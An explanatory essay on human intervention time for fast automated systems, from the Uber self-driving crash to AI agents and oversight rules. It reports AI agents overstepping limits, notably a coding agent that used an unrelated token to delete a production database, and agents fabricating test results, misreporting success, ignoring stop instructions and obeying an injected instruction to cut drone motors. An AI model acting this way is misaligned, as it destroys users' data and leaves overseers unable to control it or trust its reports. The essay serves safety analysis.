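| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar (a laser sensor) detects an unknown object; the system treats it as stationary | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 44.8 to 44.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times | |
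| 2.6 | 44.6 | "Bicycle", stationary, then moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | "Unknown", partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; a one-second delay begins | |
| About 1 | | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gently | |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Turns the wheel |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

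The system detected the pedestrian early but did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for that kind of object, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the past positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. The system therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It could have predicted her path from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

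Uber had also restricted what the system could do in an emergency, defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The system then withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could take over during that second, but the system did not signal that it had begun. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even where harder braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres.

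The car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. But a rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would not have saved the pedestrian. If the system had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact and kept within both limits, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking could build up only slowly. With the quicker build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 23 mph. Better prediction would have helped far more. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

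### A driver with time to act

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, which is less than a simple human reaction time. But the safety driver's job was to watch the road, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

The lower figure comes from the layout of the road. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the path of the pedestrian, who had just stepped into the next lane. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking, so the NTSB calculated that the driver had 1.9 seconds after the bend to start braking. This estimate seems cautious because it subtracts the stopping time from the time to impact, but a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. The car needed only about 21 metres to stop, so the driver could have waited about 2.7 seconds before braking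 fully.

Darkness is not a good explanation for the crash either. The dashboard video shows the pedestrian only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited the site at night could see much further than the video suggests. A police officer driving slowly towards the site saw a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away. The officer knew what to look for, but a driver would have needed far less distance.

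The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

The NTSB links her distraction to "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had made lapses more likely, and more dangerous, by removing a second employee from the car about five months earlier. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere, so it relied on the driver to notice what its system missed.

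### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers usually study this problem in driving simulators. A participant sits in a simulated car that drives itself until a hazard appears or the car asks the participant to take over. The take-over time runs from that moment until the participant brakes, steers or presses a button.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 such studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, about 11 times as long as a simple reaction. That figure is the mean of 520 group averages, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Take-over time therefore depends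 on how fast people choose to act as well as how fast they can.

Differences between individual drivers matter more for safety than the average does, because a car that allows only the average time to take back control will leave the slowest drivers without enough. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that a minority of drivers typically take much longer than the rest. In one experiment without an emergency, individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over sooner than they need to.

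Simulator studies could overestimate or underestimate response times. People may respond slowly because they know they cannot get hurt, but studies often leave out participants who never respond, which lowers the average time. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. The people in those cars were probably trained test drivers who were supposed to be watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a message would respond.

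### Why supervision slows people down

Someone driving by hand has to keep watching the road to steer, but someone supervising an automated car can usually look away for several seconds without any immediate consequence. The car's good performance removes the feedback that would otherwise keep the person's attention on the road. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) cites research showing that long periods of automated driving also make people sleepier, particularly on monotonous roads.

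Surprise adds to the delay. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, people who had already taken over once responded about one second faster the next time, and people responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. In most experiments, each participant takes over several times in an hour or so. A driver whose car has worked perfectly for months is more like a participant taking over for the first time.

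Drivers also take longer to respond when their hands are busy. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average, while looking at a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds. An earlier experiment by Zhang's team found that moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than noticing and processing the request. A loud alarm cannot shorten that movement, but in a few studies people responded about 1.4 seconds faster to a sound than to a visual signal alone.

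A driver who has looked away must also become aware of the traffic again, and *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* describes the time this takes as a direct source of risk. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that people who were more aware of the situation looked at the road and switched modes sooner, but awareness was less closely related to how soon they made a deliberate input. A driver can also respond quickly but badly, for example by braking hard when the car behind is close.

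A driver therefore needs longer than the average take-over time. One review that Zhang and colleagues cite concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully, and another considered ten seconds adequate. Both figures are judgements based on a few dozen studies in total, and drivers may need longer on a complicated road.

At 100 km/h, a car travels 27.8 metres every second. The table adds a stopping distance of 55 metres, which assumes steady braking at 7 metres per second squared.

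| Delay before braking | Distance during the delay | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds (simple reaction) | 7 metres | 62 metres |
| 2.7 seconds (average take-over) | 75 metres | 130 metres |
| 7 seconds (distracted driver) | 194 metres | 249 metres |

The lidar on Uber's test car had a range of just over 100 metres, and its long-range radar had a range of 180 metres. If a car travelling at 100 km/h detected a stationary obstacle 100 metres away and immediately alerted the driver, the driver would have to start braking within about 1.6 seconds, or 4.5 seconds if the obstacle were 180 metres away. A driver who needs seven seconds would be too late in both cases, however good the alarm. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensors with a longer range, and say that faster take-overs should not necessarily be the goal.

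However, Liang and colleagues found that very early requests to take back control can seem like false alarms, which drivers may ignore. They suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. The prediction would have to be accurate for the slowest drivers, whose times are the hardest to predict.

### What happens on real roads

Many cars on sale have Level 2 automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching. Such a car may give little or no warning. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two Level 2 cars on a track in China. When the cars failed to hold a bend, lane-departure warnings came 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before the cars left the lane, and lane-keeping switched off at the same moment. At 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic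 cone or a cardboard box.

The researchers designed these tests after studying real crashes. In one crash, in October 2022, a car entered a motorway exit at 111 km/h. Its steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before impact and the rest of the system 1.75 seconds before, without warning. The driver braked and steered one second after the system switched off completely. That is much quicker than the average take-over, but the car still hit the guardrail at 87 km/h.

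Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over when the danger is ahead. They added the 2.72-second average from Zhang's team to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when their own two test drivers took over. But they had told those drivers to step in once a collision was two seconds away or less, so the 1.40 seconds partly reflects that instruction. Many drivers are also slower than the 2.72-second average. The warning times from the track are better evidence than the proposed minimum.

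A much larger set of recordings, from ordinary driving, shows what happens after a person takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. They measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives a time to collision of 4 seconds.

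In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. The reason is partly mechanical. If the driver's car slows more sharply than the vehicle ahead by an amount b, then T changes at the rate

dT/dt = −1 + s b / c²

T therefore starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s. In the example above, the driver must brake 1.25 metres per second squared harder than the vehicle ahead before the danger stops growing. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. About a quarter of the conflicts had not ended after five seconds.

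These recordings show that total response time extends well past the first touch of the pedal. They cannot provide reaction times, because the drivers usually chose when to intervene and nobody knows when they first noticed a problem. The drivers' cars had openpilot, an open-source driving system, or recording equipment based on it, so the drivers may have known more about automation than most people.

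### Automatic emergency braking

With automatic emergency braking, the driver is in control and the machine steps in because the driver is too slow. Sensors measure the distance to an object ahead and how fast the gap is closing. If a collision looks likely, the car warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond.

Volvo simulated how its own warning and braking system, which Uber had disabled, would have performed in Tempe. It tested 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Without any action by the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The warning alone might not have been enough, since 2.5 seconds is less than the average take-over time.

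Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the upper limit of the system's stated range for pedestrians. But independent tests support Volvo's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. In tests by the European safety programme Euro NCAP, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph. These tests show what the brakes can do when the sensors recognise a person, but not how many crashes the system prevents in ordinary traffic. The system cannot brake for something it does not recognise, as the cardboard box in China showed.

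The system waits until the last moment or two partly because early predictions are less reliable. Five seconds before a possible collision, a pedestrian may still stop at the kerb and a driver may already be planning to brake. Waiting reduces false alarms but leaves less distance to stop. As with Patriot, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If a car checked for a collision ten times a second and wrongly braked once in every 36,000 checks, it would brake for no reason once an hour.

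Unnecessary braking can cause a crash if the driver behind is too close. Before the Tempe crash, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in 18 months. The NTSB does not attribute these crashes to false braking, but they help explain why Uber worried about sudden stops. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber was by then testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where emergencies are rarer and there is more time to check them.

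A car can also combine the two arrangements. Some cars already add braking force when the driver brakes too gently. Wang and Zhou suggest that cars should keep checking for danger after the automation switches off, because the driver's braking may be too weak to prevent a collision.

### Remote staff for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no one behind the wheel to take over, so it must do its own emergency braking. Operators like Waymo employ remote staff who help when a car meets something it cannot interpret, such as a confusing set of traffic cones. The staff can look through the car's cameras and answer a question or suggest a route, but the car still controls its own steering and brakes.

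Remote staff would be poorly placed to brake in an emergency. A taxi at 50 km/h would travel 38 metres in the 2.7 seconds someone took to respond, and further if the video arrived late. If the car first slows down or stops somewhere safe, the remote worker can take as long as the problem requires to give advice. The delay can still cause harm if the taxi has stopped in front of an ambulance.

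## AI agents that delete data in seconds

An AI agent working on a company's computers carries on unless somebody has built in a pause, unlike a driverless taxi that stops for advice. The agent is a language model connected to software tools. It reads a task, writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command, until the task is finished or something goes wrong.

### The PocketOS deletion

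PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's live production database, which these firms relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described how it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an access token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and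 Crane did not know that it also allowed deletions.

The agent sent Railway one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume also held PocketOS's backups. Crane wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent deletes the database and backups. Crane alerts Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes. |
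| Saturday 25 April | Rental firms serve customers without three months of records. Crane publishes his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion. |
| Sunday 26 April | Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data. |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway describes the recovery and its new safeguards. |

The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April, although published dates differ. Crane wrote on the Saturday that the agent had deleted the data the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database also gives 24 April. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) implies that it happened on the Saturday, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date 27 April.

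Accounts of the damage differ too, because Crane published his while recovery was still under way. PocketOS had by then restored a three-month-old backup and was reconstructing newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab later wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer had all its data back. Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described it as apparently complete. The lasting loss was therefore probably small, although the rental firms had already spent a Saturday without their bookings.

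Railway recovered the data from "disaster backups", which it keeps off-site. The agent's command had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on Railway's website, so Crane believed they were gone. Leib reports that Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, said his team restored the data 30 minutes after he connected with Crane. The deletion was reversible all along, but finding that out and getting the right people to act seem to have taken most of the two days before the recovery.

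### When a watching person could have known

An alert person can press a key within nine seconds, but that would have helped only before the command reached Railway. Railway's system deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo it. Crane does not say when the nine seconds began, and someone who first noticed the problem when the command appeared on the screen might have had less than a second to react.

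The agent had given an earlier sign of trouble when it searched unrelated files for a token. An engineer who was watching could have stopped it then, but would have needed to know more than even Crane, who thought the token could only manage web addresses. The command contained "volumeDelete", so a reader could see that it would delete something, but it identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and did not mention the production database.

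When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's later explanation may not match what produced the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on agents giving misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Still, a person reading the command could easily have made the same guess.

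Sometimes the warning comes well before the deletion. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts a July 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent had already fabricated data and test results, which gave its user a reason to revoke its access before the deletion. Afterwards it wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, which could have kept the user from trying to restore the data.

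Yan and colleagues also tested whether one mistake makes another more likely. In two collections of agent records, predictions of later errors were more accurate when they took recent errors into account. The analysis was exploratory and the labels were provisional, but it supports checking an agent more closely after its first mistake. Yan and colleagues point out that slow detection lets further errors accumulate before anyone takes over.

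*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about 18 per cent of the way through a run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Most runs involved answering questions rather than managing live systems, and a language model annotated them, so the percentages may not apply to cases like PocketOS.

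In another run that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes. A supervisor who looked at any time in the last 20 minutes could have seen that the agent was stuck, but one who checked only the final result would have found the account still renamed.

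### Slow decisions with large effects

Language models are much slower than the trading programs and flight computers in earlier cases. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, connected language models to drone autopilots and ran 1,010 simulated flights. On each turn, a model read the latest information and chose its next command. The median turn took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and turns had no time limit. Even the fastest model took more than twice as long as a simple human reaction. The software that checked each command against fixed limits on height, speed and location added a median of 0.12 milliseconds.

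The models also kept time badly. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials, and the hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds. A model could wait only by sending another request, so the length of the hover depended on how many requests it sent and how long each took. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore gave the models no task with a deadline. The autopilot steadied the drone hundreds of times a second, and on real flights a person held a radio switch that could cut the motors without going through the model.

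Other agents are even slower. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), three commercial models directing a humanoid robot took a median of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds per command with no budget limit. In one run that did not reuse stored computations from earlier in the conversation, the median rose to 48.3 seconds. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), a set of tests using computer games, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response.

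Even so, a single slow decision may do all the harm, or start a program that repeats an action at machine speed. Suppose an agent spends five seconds on one decision, writing and running a script that deletes 500 files per second. A supervisor who needs 40 seconds to notice, understand and stop the script will lose 20,000 files.

Supervisors can fall behind even when every action is small. If an agent acts every 3 seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to check each action, after ten minutes the agent has taken 200 actions and the person has checked 20. If the 50th action is a mistake, the agent makes it after two and a half minutes, but the person doesn't finish checking it until 25 minutes have passed. Making the agent wait for each check would solve this, but the agent would work about 11 times more slowly.

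### Late answers and wrong answers

More time helps someone who would have reached the right answer, but not someone who lacks the information to reach it. Recent tests of AI agents make this difference measurable. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested an agent on the same tasks under different conditions. In one, the screen waited for the agent's answer, and in another it kept changing. In a third, the screen changed but still accepted any action that had been right when the agent looked.

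In one task, the agent had to click a notification that disappeared after 4 seconds. It chose the right target but took 5.3 seconds, so it failed every time unless the screen was paused, in which case it always succeeded. In two other tasks, which involved a moving balloon and a reversing trading signal, the agent met the deadline but still failed every time because it relied on an outdated view of the screen. A supervisor who approves a command after reading an old view of a database could make the same mistake.

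*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) includes a simple way to estimate the cost of delay. Suppose that a program always chooses correctly but takes L seconds to do so, and that the right answer changes every C seconds on average. If L is much shorter than C, the share of time for which its current answer is right is roughly

1 − L / C

When the delay is 2 seconds and conditions change every 10 seconds, the answer is right about 80 per cent of the time. When they change every hour, the delay hardly matters. Fast models can still make bad judgements. In the same tests, a model called Jev responded in 0.23 seconds, but errors of judgement accounted for 35.1 per cent of its weighted time.

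Researchers disagree about how often lateness is the main problem. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) describes late understanding as the typical failure when an agent faces something that appears only briefly, such as a dialogue box that closes by itself. It proposes preparing responses in advance, much as people set an action envelope, and letting a small program trigger the one that fits. But *Omni-Life* (2026) tested assistants that should speak up at the right moment in everyday situations, and found that allowing up to ten extra seconds recovered only a small part of the missed interventions. The findings probably differ because a disappearing box is easy to understand but hard to respond to in time, whereas knowing when a person needs help is difficult at any speed.

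At PocketOS, missing information was a bigger problem than lack of time. Someone with another 30 seconds to read the command still could not have told from it which database it would delete. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked information more than time.

### A fixed rule for the urgent part

Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic RDZ*, measured how an agent handles an urgent problem from start to finish. They ran a 5G radio experiment on frequencies close to those of a simulated satellite ground station, then changed the transmitter's settings to make it interfere with the station. In a typical trial, the interference reached 6.75 times the permitted limit.

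AI agents detected the interference, worked out its cause and proposed remedies. An ordinary program chose the least disruptive remedy that would work, and another checked it against fixed limits. The agents then applied the remedy and measured the result. Over ten trials, the median times for the stages added up to 73.74 seconds.

A separate fixed rule could also block the offending frequencies whenever interference passed the limit. It computed a decision in 0.14 milliseconds, about 500,000 times faster than the agents' 73.74 seconds, but the agents' time also includes measuring the interference, applying the remedy and confirming that it worked. The rule ran only once every 100 milliseconds, and Nguyen and colleagues designed it to act within 200. Compared with that 200-millisecond limit, the agents were about 370 times slower.

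The agents' remedy cut the interference to about half the limit and kept 76 per cent of the experiment's capacity, whereas the standard procedure would have shut the experiment down. But without other protection, a real ground station would have received interference for most of those 74 seconds.

Containing the harm should therefore have a deadline, and a simple program should meet it. Finding the cause and choosing a better remedy can take longer once the harm has stopped growing. The rule in this experiment responded to the rise in interference without identifying its cause. Similarly, a program can block an agent from deleting a production database without determining why the agent issued the command. Such a rule will sometimes block a legitimate deletion, but a person can usually correct that later with little trouble.

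### Approval fatigue

Companies often rely on the agent's user to catch mistakes the software misses. Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run certain commands. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research on this practice and reported that people who have to approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

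Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 is destructive. Its user would see a destructive request about once every 50 working days. Checking every request for 20 seconds would take more than an hour a day, while approving each one after a second would take about three minutes. A careful user would go weeks at a time without seeing any benefit from the extra hour.

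In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, some experienced developers also took shortcuts, assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. Developers who had not written the code felt distant from it, which made even simple faults hard to find and fix. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of such tools also weakens the skills that reviewers need. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is less direct, since much of it comes from other uses of AI or from people's own reports, but reviewers can miss faults even when their skills are intact.

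The agent's own reports are a poor substitute for checking. In the drone study, 124 of 1,037 scored flights failed, and in 62 of those the model told the operator it had succeeded. In one case it declared the mission complete while reporting a position 1,209 metres from the launch point. A supervisor who relied on such messages would not have looked for a problem.

Asking the agent to confirm a dangerous command may not help either. Before cutting a drone's motors, Ramos Silva and Burke's server sent the model a warning and a one-time code, and acted only if the model sent the code back. The researchers then planted an instruction in the text the model was reading, telling it to cut the motors. One model returned the code and cut the motors in all ten of its trials. The simulated drone was on the ground, so it did not crash. Limits that the model could not change worked much better. The server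 refused in all 62 trials in which a model tried to send a drone outside its permitted area.

Stopping an agent by typing a message has the same weakness, because the agent itself has to act on the message. Crane cites a December 2025 incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and a Cursor agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A stop button should cut off the agent's access directly, as the radio switch did for the drones.

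### Delayed deletion, separate backups and narrow permissions

Railway already had a remedy for accidental deletion when PocketOS lost its data. If a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, in case the customer changed their mind. Commands sent directly by software used an older route that erased the volume immediately. As with the forgotten code at Knight Capital, an old and more dangerous function had remained in place. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that route and to the deletion of backups.

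The delay lengthens the intervention window, H, from perhaps a second to two days. Crane raised the alarm within 10 minutes, so he could have cancelled the deletion with almost the whole delay remaining. Less obvious losses are harder to catch. If an agent deleted a rarely used archive on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours would run out on Sunday afternoon, before most staff returned to work. The delay also offers no protection if the agent can cancel it or order an immediate erasure.

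Backups help people who notice a deletion too late to stop it, provided that the agent cannot delete the backups too. Crane argues that copies in the same volume as the original should not count as backups, and the incident supports him. Making separate copies more often reduces how much a company can lose. A separate nightly copy would have limited PocketOS's loss to about a day of bookings, compared with the three months that Crane at first thought he had lost. Staff also need to know where the copies are and how to restore them. Railway's disaster backups were little use to Crane while he did not know that they could bring back his data.

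Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In many of the others, the agent would have repeated the same faulty plan. Restoring the agent also cannot bring back a database that it has deleted on another company's computers.

Narrow permissions can prevent the deletion altogether. Crane complained that every Railway token gave its holder complete control. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admitted that the process for creating one did not make this option clear. Limiting this token to staging would have stopped the deletion, but PocketOS may have needed it to manage web addresses on the live service. PocketOS lacked a token that could manage those addresses without being able to delete anything.

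For the few destructive commands that are still necessary, Crane wants the provider to ask a person for approval through a separate channel, such as a text message. Ramos Silva and Burke likewise recommend a button that the operator presses and the model cannot reach. Such requests would have to be rare, or people would soon approve them automatically as well.

Permissions matter most for actions that no delay or backup can reverse. A company can restore a deleted file, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's medical records to a stranger. If an agent does not need to send such records outside the company, its account should not have permission to do so.

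## Rules and proposals for control when nobody can react in time

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for use in any of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

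Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can do, watch for anomalies, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state". These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

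This wording sets no time limit. If a machine does its damage in 10 milliseconds, its provider could fit a working stop button that nobody could press in time. That might satisfy the literal wording of the clause about the button. But such a button does not make oversight effective, so the provider would also need a way to reverse the damage or an automatic limit that prevents it. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for argument.

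Stopping is not always safe either. Switching off the X-29's flight computers would have destroyed the aircraft, and an AI agent halted halfway through moving customer records between two databases might leave both incomplete.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have the power to change it. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot do so. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and by that standard a button that nobody can press in time is worthless.

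A provider may build oversight measures into its system or specify measures for its customer to set up. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Act does not clearly require the customer to set up everything the provider specified, though the customer must assign competent staff, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. Article 14 may not apply to many AI agents because they are not high-risk systems. It probably would not apply to a general coding agent like the one at PocketOS.

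### Safety envelopes

Engineers already control many machines that nobody could supervise in real time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a fuel injector pump, whose automation works too quickly for human oversight. Its designers decide beforehand what it may do and build those limits into the program. To do this, they must describe the system and every situation in which the limits must hold, which is routine for a pump but much harder for a general-purpose agent.

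A safety envelope is a set of limits within which a machine may choose any action. Engineers can prove that an envelope is safe if they fully understand the system. For example, one set of rules for self-driving cars requires each car to stay far enough back to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) looked for ways to control less predictable systems.

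Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h. The front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and stops in about 48 metres. The car behind can brake at 7, after a delay of 0.1 seconds, and stops in about 58 metres, so it must keep a gap of at least 10 metres. If it relied on a person who took 2.7 seconds to respond, the gap would have to be about 82 metres. The rule includes the delay in the gap in advance, so nobody has to judge the distance during an emergency.

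Market circuit breakers are cruder because they limit price moves without a model of what causes them. Manheim proposed a compromise called a dynamic safety envelope, in which people and monitoring programs adjust the limits as conditions change. His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda. An attacker might post messages designed to teach the program to ban innocent users. If a monitor detected an unusual change in the accounts' behaviour, the program could stop learning from the new messages until someone reviewed them.

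The reviewer can work slowly because the program does not need new limits for every decision. But an attacker who changed the messages gradually might never alert the monitor. Manheim called the approach "essentially a stop-gap measure" and knew of no existing system that used it.

### Sorting one action

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* turns its reversibility test into an action envelope for security software, a set of actions that the software may take immediately and that people audit afterwards. An accountable person sets the envelope. The software may not take any other action without prior approval, even when there is no time to get it.

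Suppose a security program detects what looks like stolen data leaving a server that runs an online shop. Isolating the server would stop the leak. The factors in the paper's framework are how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly the company could undo it, whether a person has time to review the decision, whether an independent check could confirm it, and whether an attacker could manipulate the evidence.

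Isolating the server by mistake would close the shop, and an attacker might fake a leak to make that happen. But if the theft will be over in 30 seconds and an analyst needs five minutes to review the evidence, there is no time for approval. The paper therefore lets the program isolate the server by itself if the company has a tested, automatic way to restore it. Otherwise a person must approve.

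If the company has not tested a way to restore the server, approval would come four and a half minutes after the data had gone. The company must either accept that risk or build and test a way to restore it before an attack. People still have to choose between risking a mistaken shutdown and risking a successful theft, but the envelope lets them make that choice while they have time to think.

The reversibility test can also fail when a program repeats an action. If it isolates 500 servers in a second and one engineer needs ten minutes to check and reconnect each, recovery takes about 83 hours of work. The envelope must therefore limit the number of actions as well as their type.

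### Measuring whether people could intervene

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a way to measure whether a person could override a security program in time. They borrow from self-driving cars the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which a car may drive itself. Their version specifies which computers the program may act on, when, with what data and in what ways. Their measure of human intervention is a probability:

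P = Pr(qualified override within τ | s, t)

Here τ is the time limit, t is the time of the incident, and s is what the program may do by itself: only give advice, take reversible actions, take high-impact actions that people have authorised beforehand, or do nothing because someone has halted it. An organisation can estimate P from response logs, tests of the override system and records of who was on call.

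Suppose the time limit is 60 seconds. The override system works 99 per cent of the time, a qualified person is available 95 per cent of the time, and that person responds within the limit in 90 per cent of drills. If these are independent,

P = 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.85

Of 40 mistaken actions in a year, about six would go ahead without a timely override. If a qualified person were available only 60 per cent of the time at night, P would fall to 0.53 during those hours.

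Kang and colleagues' audit also requires at least 95 per cent of overrides to be made within the time limit. The team above would fail if it made only 90 per cent in time. If it reached 95 per cent it would pass, but P would still be only 0.89, because response times exclude the occasions when nobody was available or the system was down.

The result also depends on the choice of τ. An organisation could score well by allowing five minutes, even if the harm took nine seconds. P is informative about prevention only if τ plus the time the stop takes to work is shorter than the intervention window.

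Timely intervention may not be enough to avoid disruption. In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, staff have approved a large data transfer, but a program mistakes the resulting file renaming for ransomware (malicious software that locks files for payment) and isolates the server. The scenario passes the tests for override time and recovery, but customers still lose service because the program had no information about the transfer. Kang and colleagues invented the scenario to illustrate the audit, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. They suggest that the program should give advice rather than act when its information about planned changes is missing or out of date.

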